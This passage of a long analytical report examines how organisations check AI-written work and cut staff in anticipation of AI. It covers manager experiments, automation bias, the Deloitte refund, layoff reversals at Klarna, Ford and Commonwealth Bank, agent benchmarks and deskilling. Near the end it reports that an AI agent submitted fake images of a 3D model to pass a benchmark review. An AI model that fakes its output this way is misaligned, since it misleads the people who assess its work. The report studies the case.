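Managers may also check AI output differently depending on what they call the AI. Some companies now give names and job titles to their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

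About a week later, 857 of these managers took part in an experiment. They had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could, all with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Only the stated author differed between groups. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's chart. The last group read the same about Alex, a human employee. The analysis covers the 813 managers who passed an attention check, 713 of whom submitted reviews.

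Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee made no statistically significant difference to how well managers reviewed the documents, how often they asked for another review, or whom they held responsible. Managers did not review especially well under any label. Those in the AI-tool group caught about 41 per cent of the planted errors, and about 30 per cent of the passages they flagged were fine. The managers regularly reviewed documents of this kind, though they had only 20 minutes. A manager with no knowledge of the field would presumably do worse.

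The label did matter among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts. Wiles and colleagues scored each review by

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where recall is the share of errors that the manager caught, and precision is the share of flagged passages that really were errors. In this subgroup the average score was 0.44 for the AI tool and about 0.37 for the AI employee, a drop of 16 per cent.

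The managers also decided whether to ask for someone else to review the documents. With nothing at stake, nearly all of them did. Wiles and colleagues then attached stakes to the choice. A manager who asked for a review gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had caught more than half. With these stakes, half of the managers in the subgroup's AI-tool group asked for a review. The AI-employee label raised that share by 22 percentage points, a relative increase of 44 per cent.

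The managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their leaders. In the subgroup, those who had the AI tool gave themselves 51 points and the AI 19. When the AI was labelled an employee, managers gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more.

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the shift in responsibility by comparing an AI agent to a spreadsheet. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks she made it, but if she had been calling the spreadsheet Steve, she might start to think Steve made it. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager said in an interview that people at their organisation ask why "Kevin", an AI agent, made a mistake. Kevin can't lose a bonus or face a lawsuit, so any responsibility people assign to it falls on nobody. Matthew Kropp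 of the Boston Consulting Group, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, that "there can’t actually be accountability for an AI."

Kropp also describes the extra requests for review as "passing the buck", but the data are consistent with a kinder interpretation. In the subgroup, the AI-employee label made managers' requests match their performance better, as more of the managers who had missed most of the errors asked for help. Any increase in requests would partly have this effect, because the average manager caught well under half of the errors and asking was usually the answer that earned the reward. Still, a manager who knows she has done a poor review and asks for another is behaving sensibly, even if it takes an hour of a colleague's time.

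The subgroup result may rest on few managers. Wiles and colleagues do not give the size of the subgroup, but if 23 per cent of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 members, or roughly 60 for each label, and a few unusual reviewers could move the averages noticeably. The researchers registered their outcomes in advance but do not say that they also registered this way of dividing the sample. Membership of the subgroup was not random, and companies with AI agents on the chart are larger and more often in technology and finance. The researchers found that company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI did not produce the same pattern, which makes those explanations less likely, but other differences may remain. The evidence is strongest for the requests for review. For the shift in responsibility, the contrast between the subgroup and everyone else reaches only the 10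 per cent level of significance, a weak standard when a study examines many outcomes.

All these figures come from a March 2026 draft marked as preliminary. HCAMag describes a July version with the same 16 per cent drop in the same subgroup. Other accounts leave out the restriction to that subgroup. Rogelberg presents the effect as general, and the Boston Consulting Group's summary of a magazine article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, gives a figure of 18 per cent fewer errors as if it applied to all managers. In the March draft, the average scores for the human employee and the AI tool were practically the same, although HCAMag and Krass report that managers checked most carefully when they believed a human had done the work. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a new job title for the AI will make managers careless at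 a company where AI agents are not already on the organisation chart, but an executive who read only the press coverage would expect it to make all of her managers careless.

### Following the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied it in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 people who do small paid tasks online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Next to each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, which the participant had to accept or mark as wrong. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

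People caught 82 per cent of the errors in which a figure was mistyped and about 77 per cent of those in which it came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they had to understand the rules for counting emissions to spot. Similarly, the manager reading the pumping-station assessment would probably notice that a table gives the floor area as 1,200 square metres and the text as 2,100, but probably not that the calculation leaves out the vibration of the pump.

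Half of the participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate tenth, on top of a payment of £1.95, so the average participant could expect about 7 pence. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best. The results for the different kinds of error support the second explanation, at least for the hard errors, because a bonus can't teach anyone emissions accounting during a task. A larger bonus might still make people check things they know how to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

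Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree with the AI. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. People treated the AI's later suggestions the same whether its first three were all correct or all wrong. Their attitudes to AI mattered more, and those who distrusted it were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures.

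Fahn and Li argue that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it, because a second check seems less likely to find anything. They do not name the studies they have in mind. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested a similar idea in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In their online experiment, people checked facts with the help of AI predictions and put in less effort when the AI was confident. However, the AI was assessing the claims itself rather than approving somebody else's work. Putting in less effort is not necessarily a mistake, because if the AI is nearly always right when it is confident, people can make better use of their time elsewhere.

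Managers take a greater risk in relying on "the system has checked it" when that could mean almost anything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on drafts written by another AI, and measured their effort by how many facts they looked up, with nine lookups covering every line of a draft. The reviewers caught 32 per cent of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine. But when the reviewers chose how many facts to look up, they looked up either none or all nine in 96 per cent of 120 reviews. They switched from none to nine as the error rate they were working with rose from 2 to 5 per cent.

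That behaviour was reasonable, because at an error rate of 5 per cent a full check took 27 minutes, while skipping it led to an expected 30 minutes of later trouble. At 2 per cent, the expected trouble would be only 12 minutes. The difficulty arises if someone gives the reviewer the wrong rate. Suppose the water company tells an AI reviewer that 2 per cent of assessments contain errors, when the true figure is 15 per cent. The reviewer may then approve every assessment without looking anything up, and the manager will still see a note that each one passed review.

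Showing people more of an AI's work doesn't necessarily help them check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants using the standard display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries, missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. A manager who gets a clearer summary of an assessment may likewise approve it with more confidence and be wrong about as often.

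Better tools can also leave reviewers with harder errors to find. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people notice when commercial face-recognition software has wrongly matched two people. Even untrained reviewers caught many of the false matches. Stricter settings reduced the number of false matches, but reviewers became less effective at spotting those that remained, presumably because the faces looked more alike. The same may be true of reports. An AI that no longer invents references or contradicts itself will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be errors that only an engineer would catch.

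### The Deloitte refund

The Deloitte Australia report mentioned earlier went through every stage of such a chain before anyone outside noticed the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned it, under a contract worth 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000), to review a computer system that applies automatic penalties to people on welfare. Deloitte's staff produced the report, the firm put its name to it, and the department accepted and published it.

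The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report. The first he noticed was a book credited to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge alerted the press, and Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

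Deloitte lost part of its fee and some of its reputation. Fahn and Li also count the work of correcting the report, the loss of trust and the friction over the contract, and the department bore part of this burden. The department had the least reason to check the references, since it had hired a large firm to do careful work. Deloitte, whose name was on the cover, could have checked them easily, but either it did not or its check failed.

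The errors came to light because the report was public and a specialist happened to read it. Few internal documents get such a reader. The pumping-station assessment will stay in the water company's files, and the developer will see only the letter. Well-known cases such as Deloitte's also tend to involve invented books and quotations, because an outsider can prove within minutes that those are false. We can learn little from these cases about how often AI-written reports reach the wrong conclusion from real sources, an error that is harder to prove and less newsworthy.

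### Relying on work one cannot judge

Managers were approving work they could not judge long before AI. Finance directors sign tax returns that only their advisers understand, and hospital boards approve equipment that none of their members could operate. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* likens delegating work to an AI agent to delegating it to people, and warns that alarm about new technologies often goes beyond the evidence. Delegation to people can go very badly. Barings, the British bank in the title, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, hid losses of more than £800 million. His superiors did not understand his trades and had let him run the office that recorded them.

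Relying on an AI system is comparable to delegating to a person, but the comparison doesn't show how much to trust the system. An engineer could lose her licence and reputation, and the manager can ask her how sure she is. An AI system has no such stake in its work, but it is much easier to test than an engineer. If nobody tests it, the planner, the officer and the manager have neither kind of assurance.

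People who know little about a subject can still get good results from AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of AI teammates. On their own they got slightly more than a third of the answers right, and an AI picked at random got a little over half. Together they got 81.7 per cent, more than the three-quarters they would have scored by always following whichever AI teammate was best for the question. The final answer differed from what both AIs had proposed in only 7.7 per cent of cases, so people contributed mainly by choosing well between the suggestions. They sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, but they corrected their own errors far more often. A manager with a single long assessment has a harder task, because she has no second answer to compare it with. She could ask for one, but agreement between two similar AI systems would be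 weaker evidence than it seems.

Trusting AI output too little also does harm. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, only 21 per cent of participants accepted a correct figure that they could recognise as correct only if they knew two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. People who lack the knowledge to catch errors can also reject sound work, and a manager who turns down a correct assessment may leave 400 houses unbuilt. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checkers gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they overrated their own judgement.

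Some reviewers already treat AI output with more suspicion than human work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed programmers who review proposed changes to software, and 50.9 per cent of those who compared AI and human changes said they scrutinise the AI ones more strictly. They reported relying less on explanations and trust in the author, and more on running tests and finding a person who would answer for the change, but they did not report using more kinds of check. Reviewers may be less careful on a busy day than they say they are. Programmers can also test code they are suspicious of, whereas a manager who is suspicious of an engineering report can only refuse it or pay for a check.

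The manager does not have to make the same choice every time. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiment that the best way to divide decisions between people and AI was to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass the uncertain cases to people, along with its predictions. Showing people those predictions added almost nothing once the AI was handling the confident cases. The equivalent at the water company would be to approve the confident assessments unread and send the doubtful ones to the engineer. That works only if the AI is right more often when it is confident. Agarwal and colleagues had data on this for their fact-checking task, but the manager can judge only by how confident an assessment sounds until somebody compares a sample of assessments with an engineer's findings.

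## Cutting staff before the replacement is tested

The manager at the water company could decide against consulting an engineer, but the company still employed engineers. Executives make a similar choice on a larger scale when they cut jobs because they expect AI to take over the work. If the AI performs worse than they expected, the people who would have noticed may already have left.

### From a demonstration to a cut

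The water company's chief executive might watch an AI system assess three pumping stations in half an hour and be persuaded because the company's engineers agree with all three answers. But a system that is right only 80 per cent of the time has about an even chance of getting all three right, and the supplier may have picked stations that suit its product.

She then decides that the engineering department should shrink from twenty people to twelve. A target like hers may be based on an estimate of how much of the work AI can do, which is easy to misread. For example, a call centre might receive 750 easy calls a day, lasting four minutes each, and 250 hard ones, lasting sixteen. An AI that answers every easy call would handle 75 per cent of the calls but save only 43 per cent of the staff's time. If the company cut three-quarters of its staff, those who remained would have 1,750 minutes a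 day for 4,000 minutes of hard calls.

Something similar may have happened at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI job cuts risk weakening business judgement*, Klarna cut about 700 jobs between 2022 and 2024, mainly in customer service, and its AI assistant came to handle up to three-quarters of customer conversations. By early 2025, customers with complex problems were becoming less satisfied. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had gone too far and put too much weight on cost, and Klarna began hiring people again.

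When eight of the water company's engineers leave, the company also loses work that was never in their job descriptions. Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester calls this "invisible work" in Bussewitz (2026), *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*. In the same article, the management professor Brooks Holtom says that companies spend too little time finding out where people add value. For example, one of the eight engineers might have phoned the maintenance crew before trusting an old drawing. The company would learn that these calls mattered only if an assessment relied on an outdated drawing and someone traced the cracked floor back to it.

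Ford found such a gap in its quality control. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company spent three years recruiting 350 veteran engineers, who now run compulsory weekly reviews to find weak points in designs before they reach the factory. They also train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that performed badly. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that AI and a set of design requirements would be enough for a high-quality product. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* adds that some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems.

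Ford hired 350 experienced engineers over three years, including former employees and people from its suppliers. Some accounts reduce this to firing and rehiring. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, writes that Ford let its veteran inspectors go and put 350 of them back to work in June 2026. Ford also kept its AI, including a system that inspects parts with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. The company rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, but the veterans' reviews were only one of several changes it made. Ford's experience is better evidence that AI can miss what experienced engineers know than that layoffs caused the problem.

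### Why the cut can pay the person who makes it

If each of the eight engineers costs $150,000 a year, the water company saves $1.2 million a year. Suppose the errors they would have caught start to appear in the fourth year and cost $2 million a year from then on. Over ten years the company saves $12 million and loses $14 million. A chief executive who leaves after three years can point to $3.6 million in savings and no losses. The delay resembles the "grace period" that Repenning and Sterman describe in factories that skip maintenance.

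She may also hope that investors will welcome the cuts. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) reports a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years. Announcements of AI investment and AI-related job cuts rose together, and some companies cut staff first to free money for AI. Shares in Block, a financial technology company, jumped when it announced AI-related cuts. That was unusual. On average, share prices barely moved, and in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. The average reaction doesn't show whether the cuts were wise, because investors may already have expected them.

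Rivals add to the pressure. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 604 chief executives, half of whom believed their jobs depended on getting AI right by 2026. A chief executive who keeps her engineers while rivals cut theirs will look wasteful if the AI works. Cutting too can be safer for her, even when she thinks her rivals are probably wrong, because if the AI fails, her board will find it harder to blame her for a mistake everyone else made.

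Talk of job losses may also reduce hiring before AI does any of the work. In an experiment reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain each watched one of three short videos. One gave neutral facts about AI companies, one presented evidence that AI raises productivity, and one presented evidence that it displaces workers. Managers who saw the video about displacement became much less willing to adopt AI or argue for it, but they also planned lower staffing. About 58 per cent of them had staffing plans below the neutral group's average, compared with an expected 50 per cent if the video had no effect.

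Those managers planned to have fewer people and less AI, so they did not simply want to replace people with AI. Because Merritt and colleagues assigned the videos at random, the difference is good evidence that the video changed what managers intended. However, the researchers measured intentions a few minutes later and did not track whom the managers went on to hire.

### How many cuts run ahead of the AI

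Surveys of executives give very different impressions of how common AI-related job cuts are. Almost every chief executive expected some in a survey described in Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, but fewer than one in ten did in the survey reported in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses the best-documented figures, which come from a survey that Duke University runs with two regional branches of the US Federal Reserve.

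| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mercer | Chief executives, in a wider survey of nearly 12,000 people | 99% expect AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years |
| Davenport and Srinivasan, December 2025 | 1,006 executives worldwide | 60% have already cut jobs in anticipation of AI |
| Duke and the Federal Reserve, late 2025 | 734 financial executives in the US | 44% expect AI to replace some roles or responsibilities |
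| KPMG, January and February 2026 | 100 chief executives of US companies with revenue above $500 million | 9% plan to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A company that cuts 50 clerks and hires 60 engineers has cut jobs because of AI, but its chief executive could truthfully tell KPMG that she plans to hire, and 55 per cent of those KPMG surveyed expected AI to increase hiring. KPMG also asked about only one year. When it asked chief executives around the world the previous summer about the next two to five years, 35 per cent planned reductions in some areas. The later survey had only 100 respondents, so the true share of large American companies planning cuts could easily be 5 or 15 per cent.

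In a survey of executives by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, two specialists in how companies use AI, 39 per cent said they had made low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21 per cent said they had made large ones, Work Forward reports. Another 29 per cent were hiring fewer people for the same reason. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI that was already in use.

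HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* cites a later report by Davenport and Srinivasan for the claim that cuts in anticipation of AI are thirty times as common as cuts from actual implementation. That ratio appears to come from dividing the 60 per cent of companies that made cuts of any size in anticipation by the 2 per cent that made large cuts after implementation. Comparing only large cuts gives a ratio of about ten to one. Both ratios count companies, so they do not show how many people lost their jobs. Ninety per cent of the executives surveyed said they were getting a moderate or great deal of value from AI, but a tool can be valuable to the people who use it without being able to do their jobs alone.

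The Duke survey suggests that many companies expect to cut a few jobs each. Baslandze and colleagues estimated from the executives' expectations that the American economy would have about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026 because of AI, less than 0.4 per cent of the workforce. Sampling error alone gives a range of 262,000 to 741,000. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforce by an average of 0.7 per cent, while small ones expected it to grow slightly. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) reports that the survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026, so the executives had not yet seen how much AI would improve during 2026.

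Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, compares those 502,000 jobs with the 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The comparison is misleading because the 502,000 is a net change in employment, which includes posts that companies never fill, while the 55,000 counts people whom employers said they were dismissing. A company can shrink for years without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace people who leave.

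Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. More than 80 per cent said AI had had no impact on their company's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Cuts that AI only gets the blame for

When an employer announces "AI-related" cuts, AI may already do the work, or the employer may expect it to do so soon. The employer may also be cutting wages to pay for AI equipment, or may have needed to save money anyway and found AI a convenient explanation. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that employers attributed 49,135 layoffs to AI in roughly the first four months of 2026. Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that said they needed to free up cash for their AI spending. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has acknowledged that some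 employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice called "AI washing", and that others really are replacing people.

In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, 59 per cent said that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial trouble. NJBIA, a New Jersey employers' association, reports that 17 per cent said this described them exactly and 42 per cent somewhat. Only 9 per cent said that AI had fully replaced some roles, while 45 per cent said it had partly reduced the need for new staff and another 45 per cent reported little or no effect. Hiring managers may not know why executives ordered a cut, so the survey is better evidence of how companies explain cuts than of what caused them.

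When a company blames AI for a layoff that had other causes, all of the work remains and fewer people are left to do it. They then have a stronger reason to hand tasks to AI and less time to check the results. In the terms of the model by Huang and colleagues, both doing the job by hand and checking the AI's work have become more burdensome for them. The company can therefore come to depend on unchecked AI even though AI didn't cause the layoff.

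### Whether the cuts produce returns

In the third quarter of 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80 per cent reported workforce reductions. The rate was nearly the same among those who reported high returns from the technology and those who reported modest or negative returns.

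If cutting staff were the main way to make automation profitable, the companies with high returns should have cut more often. Gartner's finding is evidence against that, but it doesn't show that the cuts did harm. The executives judged their own returns, and comparing how many companies made cuts can miss differences in how deep the cuts were. UNSW BusinessThink concludes that these companies gave up institutional knowledge for no measurable gain, which goes further than the evidence. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who worked on the survey, told Angelo that many of the reductions looked like small one-off exercises.

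Ma argues that layoffs defeat their own purpose because frightened employees resist the new tools. In millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor, comments about AI were more negative than the reviews in general, and they became sharply more negative after a company announced AI-related layoffs. Companies where staff felt better about AI were also more productive. The timing makes it plausible that layoffs worsen employees' views of AI, but the link between those views and productivity is only a correlation. Falling sales, for example, may cause low productivity, unhappy staff and layoffs.

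### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of an AI "voice bot" that answered calls. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, staff told the union that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to be open about the number of calls.

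The bank reversed the decision in August. It told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). It apologised to the 45 employees and said it should have been more thorough. The employees could stay in their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

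The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week off staff while the total rises by more than 2,000. The number of staff the bank needs depends on how many calls they still have to answer, and the union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would continue for months. Even the bank's own figure seems a weak basis for the cut, since 2,000 calls a week divided among 45 people is about nine each per working day. That would fill a day only if the calls were very long or the staff had many other duties.

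This mistake came to light within weeks because customers were left waiting on the phone, the employees knew what was happening, and a union could take their account to a tribunal. When an engineer stops checking assessments, there is no queue to reveal the problem, and the people who would have caught an unsound assessment are no longer there to complain.

Commonwealth Bank continued to pursue AI and cut jobs. iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reports a later round of cuts. Neely (2026), in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, describes how the bank has since broken every role into tasks and the skills they need, to see which tasks AI might take over and where staff could move. Such a map should prevent the call-centre error of treating a share of tasks as a share of jobs, but it will still miss invisible work unless somebody asks the staff about it. AAP's *Bank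 bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of parliamentary questions about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring.

### How often companies change their minds

By autumn 2026 reversals were common enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", though Bussewitz reported in October that nobody knows how common they are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that sells employment tests, told her that companies do not always publicise reversals, since shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts. The article's named examples of reversals were still Klarna and Ford. Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger had recently announced new AI-related cuts.

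Surveys suggest that reversals are widespread, but some of the numbers are hard to believe. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) describes an SHL survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Among the Americans, 19 per cent said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them back. Angelo uses an American total of roughly 125 million jobs, and 19 per cent of that would be about 24 million people. American employers attributed little more than 100,000 layoffs to AI in 2025 and early 2026. That count misses many cases, but it is unlikely to miss 99 per cent of them. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as replacement, or answered the survey carelessly.

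Among employers that had already made cuts, nearly a third had rehired between a quarter and a half of the roles they cut, and another 36 per cent had rehired more than half, according to Careerminds research cited by HRD. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports Forrester's figure that 55 per cent of employers regret AI-related layoffs, and its forecast that companies will quietly reverse half of those layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower pay. Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* gives the same 55 per cent, from an international survey of 1,000 business leaders published in April 2025. The two figures may well have a single origin. If so, they are one piece of evidence, and it does not cover the much better AI of late 2026.

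### The case for moving early

An executive who cuts jobs in anticipation of AI is betting that it will soon be good enough, and over the past year that has often been a reasonable expectation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers compare each result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

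When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to that standard. By mid-2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for its new model, more than sixteen times the record of thirteen months earlier. Part of the progress came from better ways of running the models. In the mid-2026 tests, for instance, a second AI agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for correction. Companies can use the same methods, so they can benefit from these gains too. Anyone who had planned around the 2025 score would have badly underestimated what AI could do by the end of 2026.

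A reorganisation also takes time. A company that needs a year to negotiate redundancies and change its procedures has to begin before the AI is ready or finish long afterwards. But a forecast that AI will be able to do a job next year is mainly a reason to cut the job next year. Suppose a team costs $1 million a year and an AI system costs $100,000. If next year's version will make almost no costly errors but this year's would make errors costing $1.5 million, a company that cuts the team now saves $900,000 in the first year but loses $1.5 million to errors. It would do better to wait, even though its forecast is correct. If this year's errors would cost only $500,000, cutting now would leave it $400,000 better off.

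Organisations that cut staff early are therefore most likely to be right where errors do little harm and are noticed quickly, as with routine questions from staff. Illingworth notes that IBM's AI agent for human resources answers 94 per cent of queries, while the company is tripling its graduate hiring.

An executive cannot learn from an average score which jobs fall into that category. Two departments might each do ten kinds of work in equal amounts, with an AI that succeeds 40 per cent of the time in both. In the first, the AI always succeeds at four kinds of work and always fails at the other six, so the department can hand over those four as soon as it knows which they are. In the second, the AI succeeds 40 per cent of the time at every kind, so the department cannot safely hand over any of the work without checking all of it. The choice of tool also matters, since the other models in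 Anthropic's comparison scored only about 18 to 21 per cent on the same index.

A department needs people who can judge the work to find out which of the two situations it is in. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes what happened when the Center for AI Safety tried using AI to judge the projects. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated one model's success by a factor of about 2.5 and another's by a factor of nearly 3. In one project an AI had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model and examining its geometry. A design company that had already dismissed its 3D modellers might have had nobody who could do that. A company could avoid this by running the AI alongside its staff for a while before deciding who should leave.

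Partial success can also look more useful than it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met about 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models a month later, two of them newer, and that none reached the standard it expects of an employee. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save its author a good deal of time, but somebody still has to identify what is missing and supply it.

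### Where the next checkers come from

People usually learn to check work by first doing it. A junior engineer calculates loads for years, makes mistakes and has a senior colleague correct them. If AI takes over the junior work, companies save the junior salaries but stop training the people who could later tell whether the AI is right. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

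When a company stops hiring juniors, the shortage of experienced checkers appears only years later. Say the water company has eight engineers experienced enough to check assessments, one of whom retires each year, and a junior needs six years to reach that level. The company has always hired one junior a year. If it hires its last one in 2026, the trainees it already has will replace everyone who retires through 2032, and the policy will seem harmless. From 2033 the number of checkers will fall by one a year. Even if the company notices at once and hires a junior in 2033, it will be down to two checkers before the new one is ready in 2039.

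A company that stops training junior engineers can hire experienced ones from its competitors, but if every company does this, there will be too few to hire. Each company still has a reason to let others pay for the training, as companies did long before AI, and that reason is stronger when AI can do junior work cheaply.

The share of chief executives planning to reduce junior roles rose from 17 to 43 per cent in a year, according to a survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman cited by Tom's Hardware. But in the same survey, companies reporting better returns from AI were somewhat more likely than others to be shifting towards junior staff. A European Central Bank analysis found no significant overall difference in job creation between companies that use AI and those that do not.

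The best-known evidence on actual employment comes from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Work Forward reports that he found a 13 per cent decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, and put it at 16 per cent a few months later. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, object that half of the decline had appeared by June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, and find it implausible that companies across the economy had reorganised around AI so quickly.

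Their objection is strong if one assumes that companies stopped hiring because AI was already doing the work. A company can freeze hiring in anticipation of AI without reorganising anything, and Davenport and Srinivasan found that many later did. But the early timing also fits explanations unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom. The link between AI and the decline in junior jobs remains a correlation, and how much of the decline AI caused is in dispute.

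Experienced people may lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on AI to direct their attention. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

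The evidence that AI can hinder learning is firmer. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. That group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the group without AI. Those who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code, although the more curious programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

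MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) presents Catalini's more hopeful argument that AI could also let trainees practise and compress years of experience into months. A trainee at the water company could work through hundreds of simulated pumping stations, some with hidden faults, and learn at once which faults she had missed. It is hard to tell from the research so far whether such training produces good checkers, because the studies have followed people for hours or months, while an engineer takes years to train.

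## What AI-written applications still reveal about the applicant

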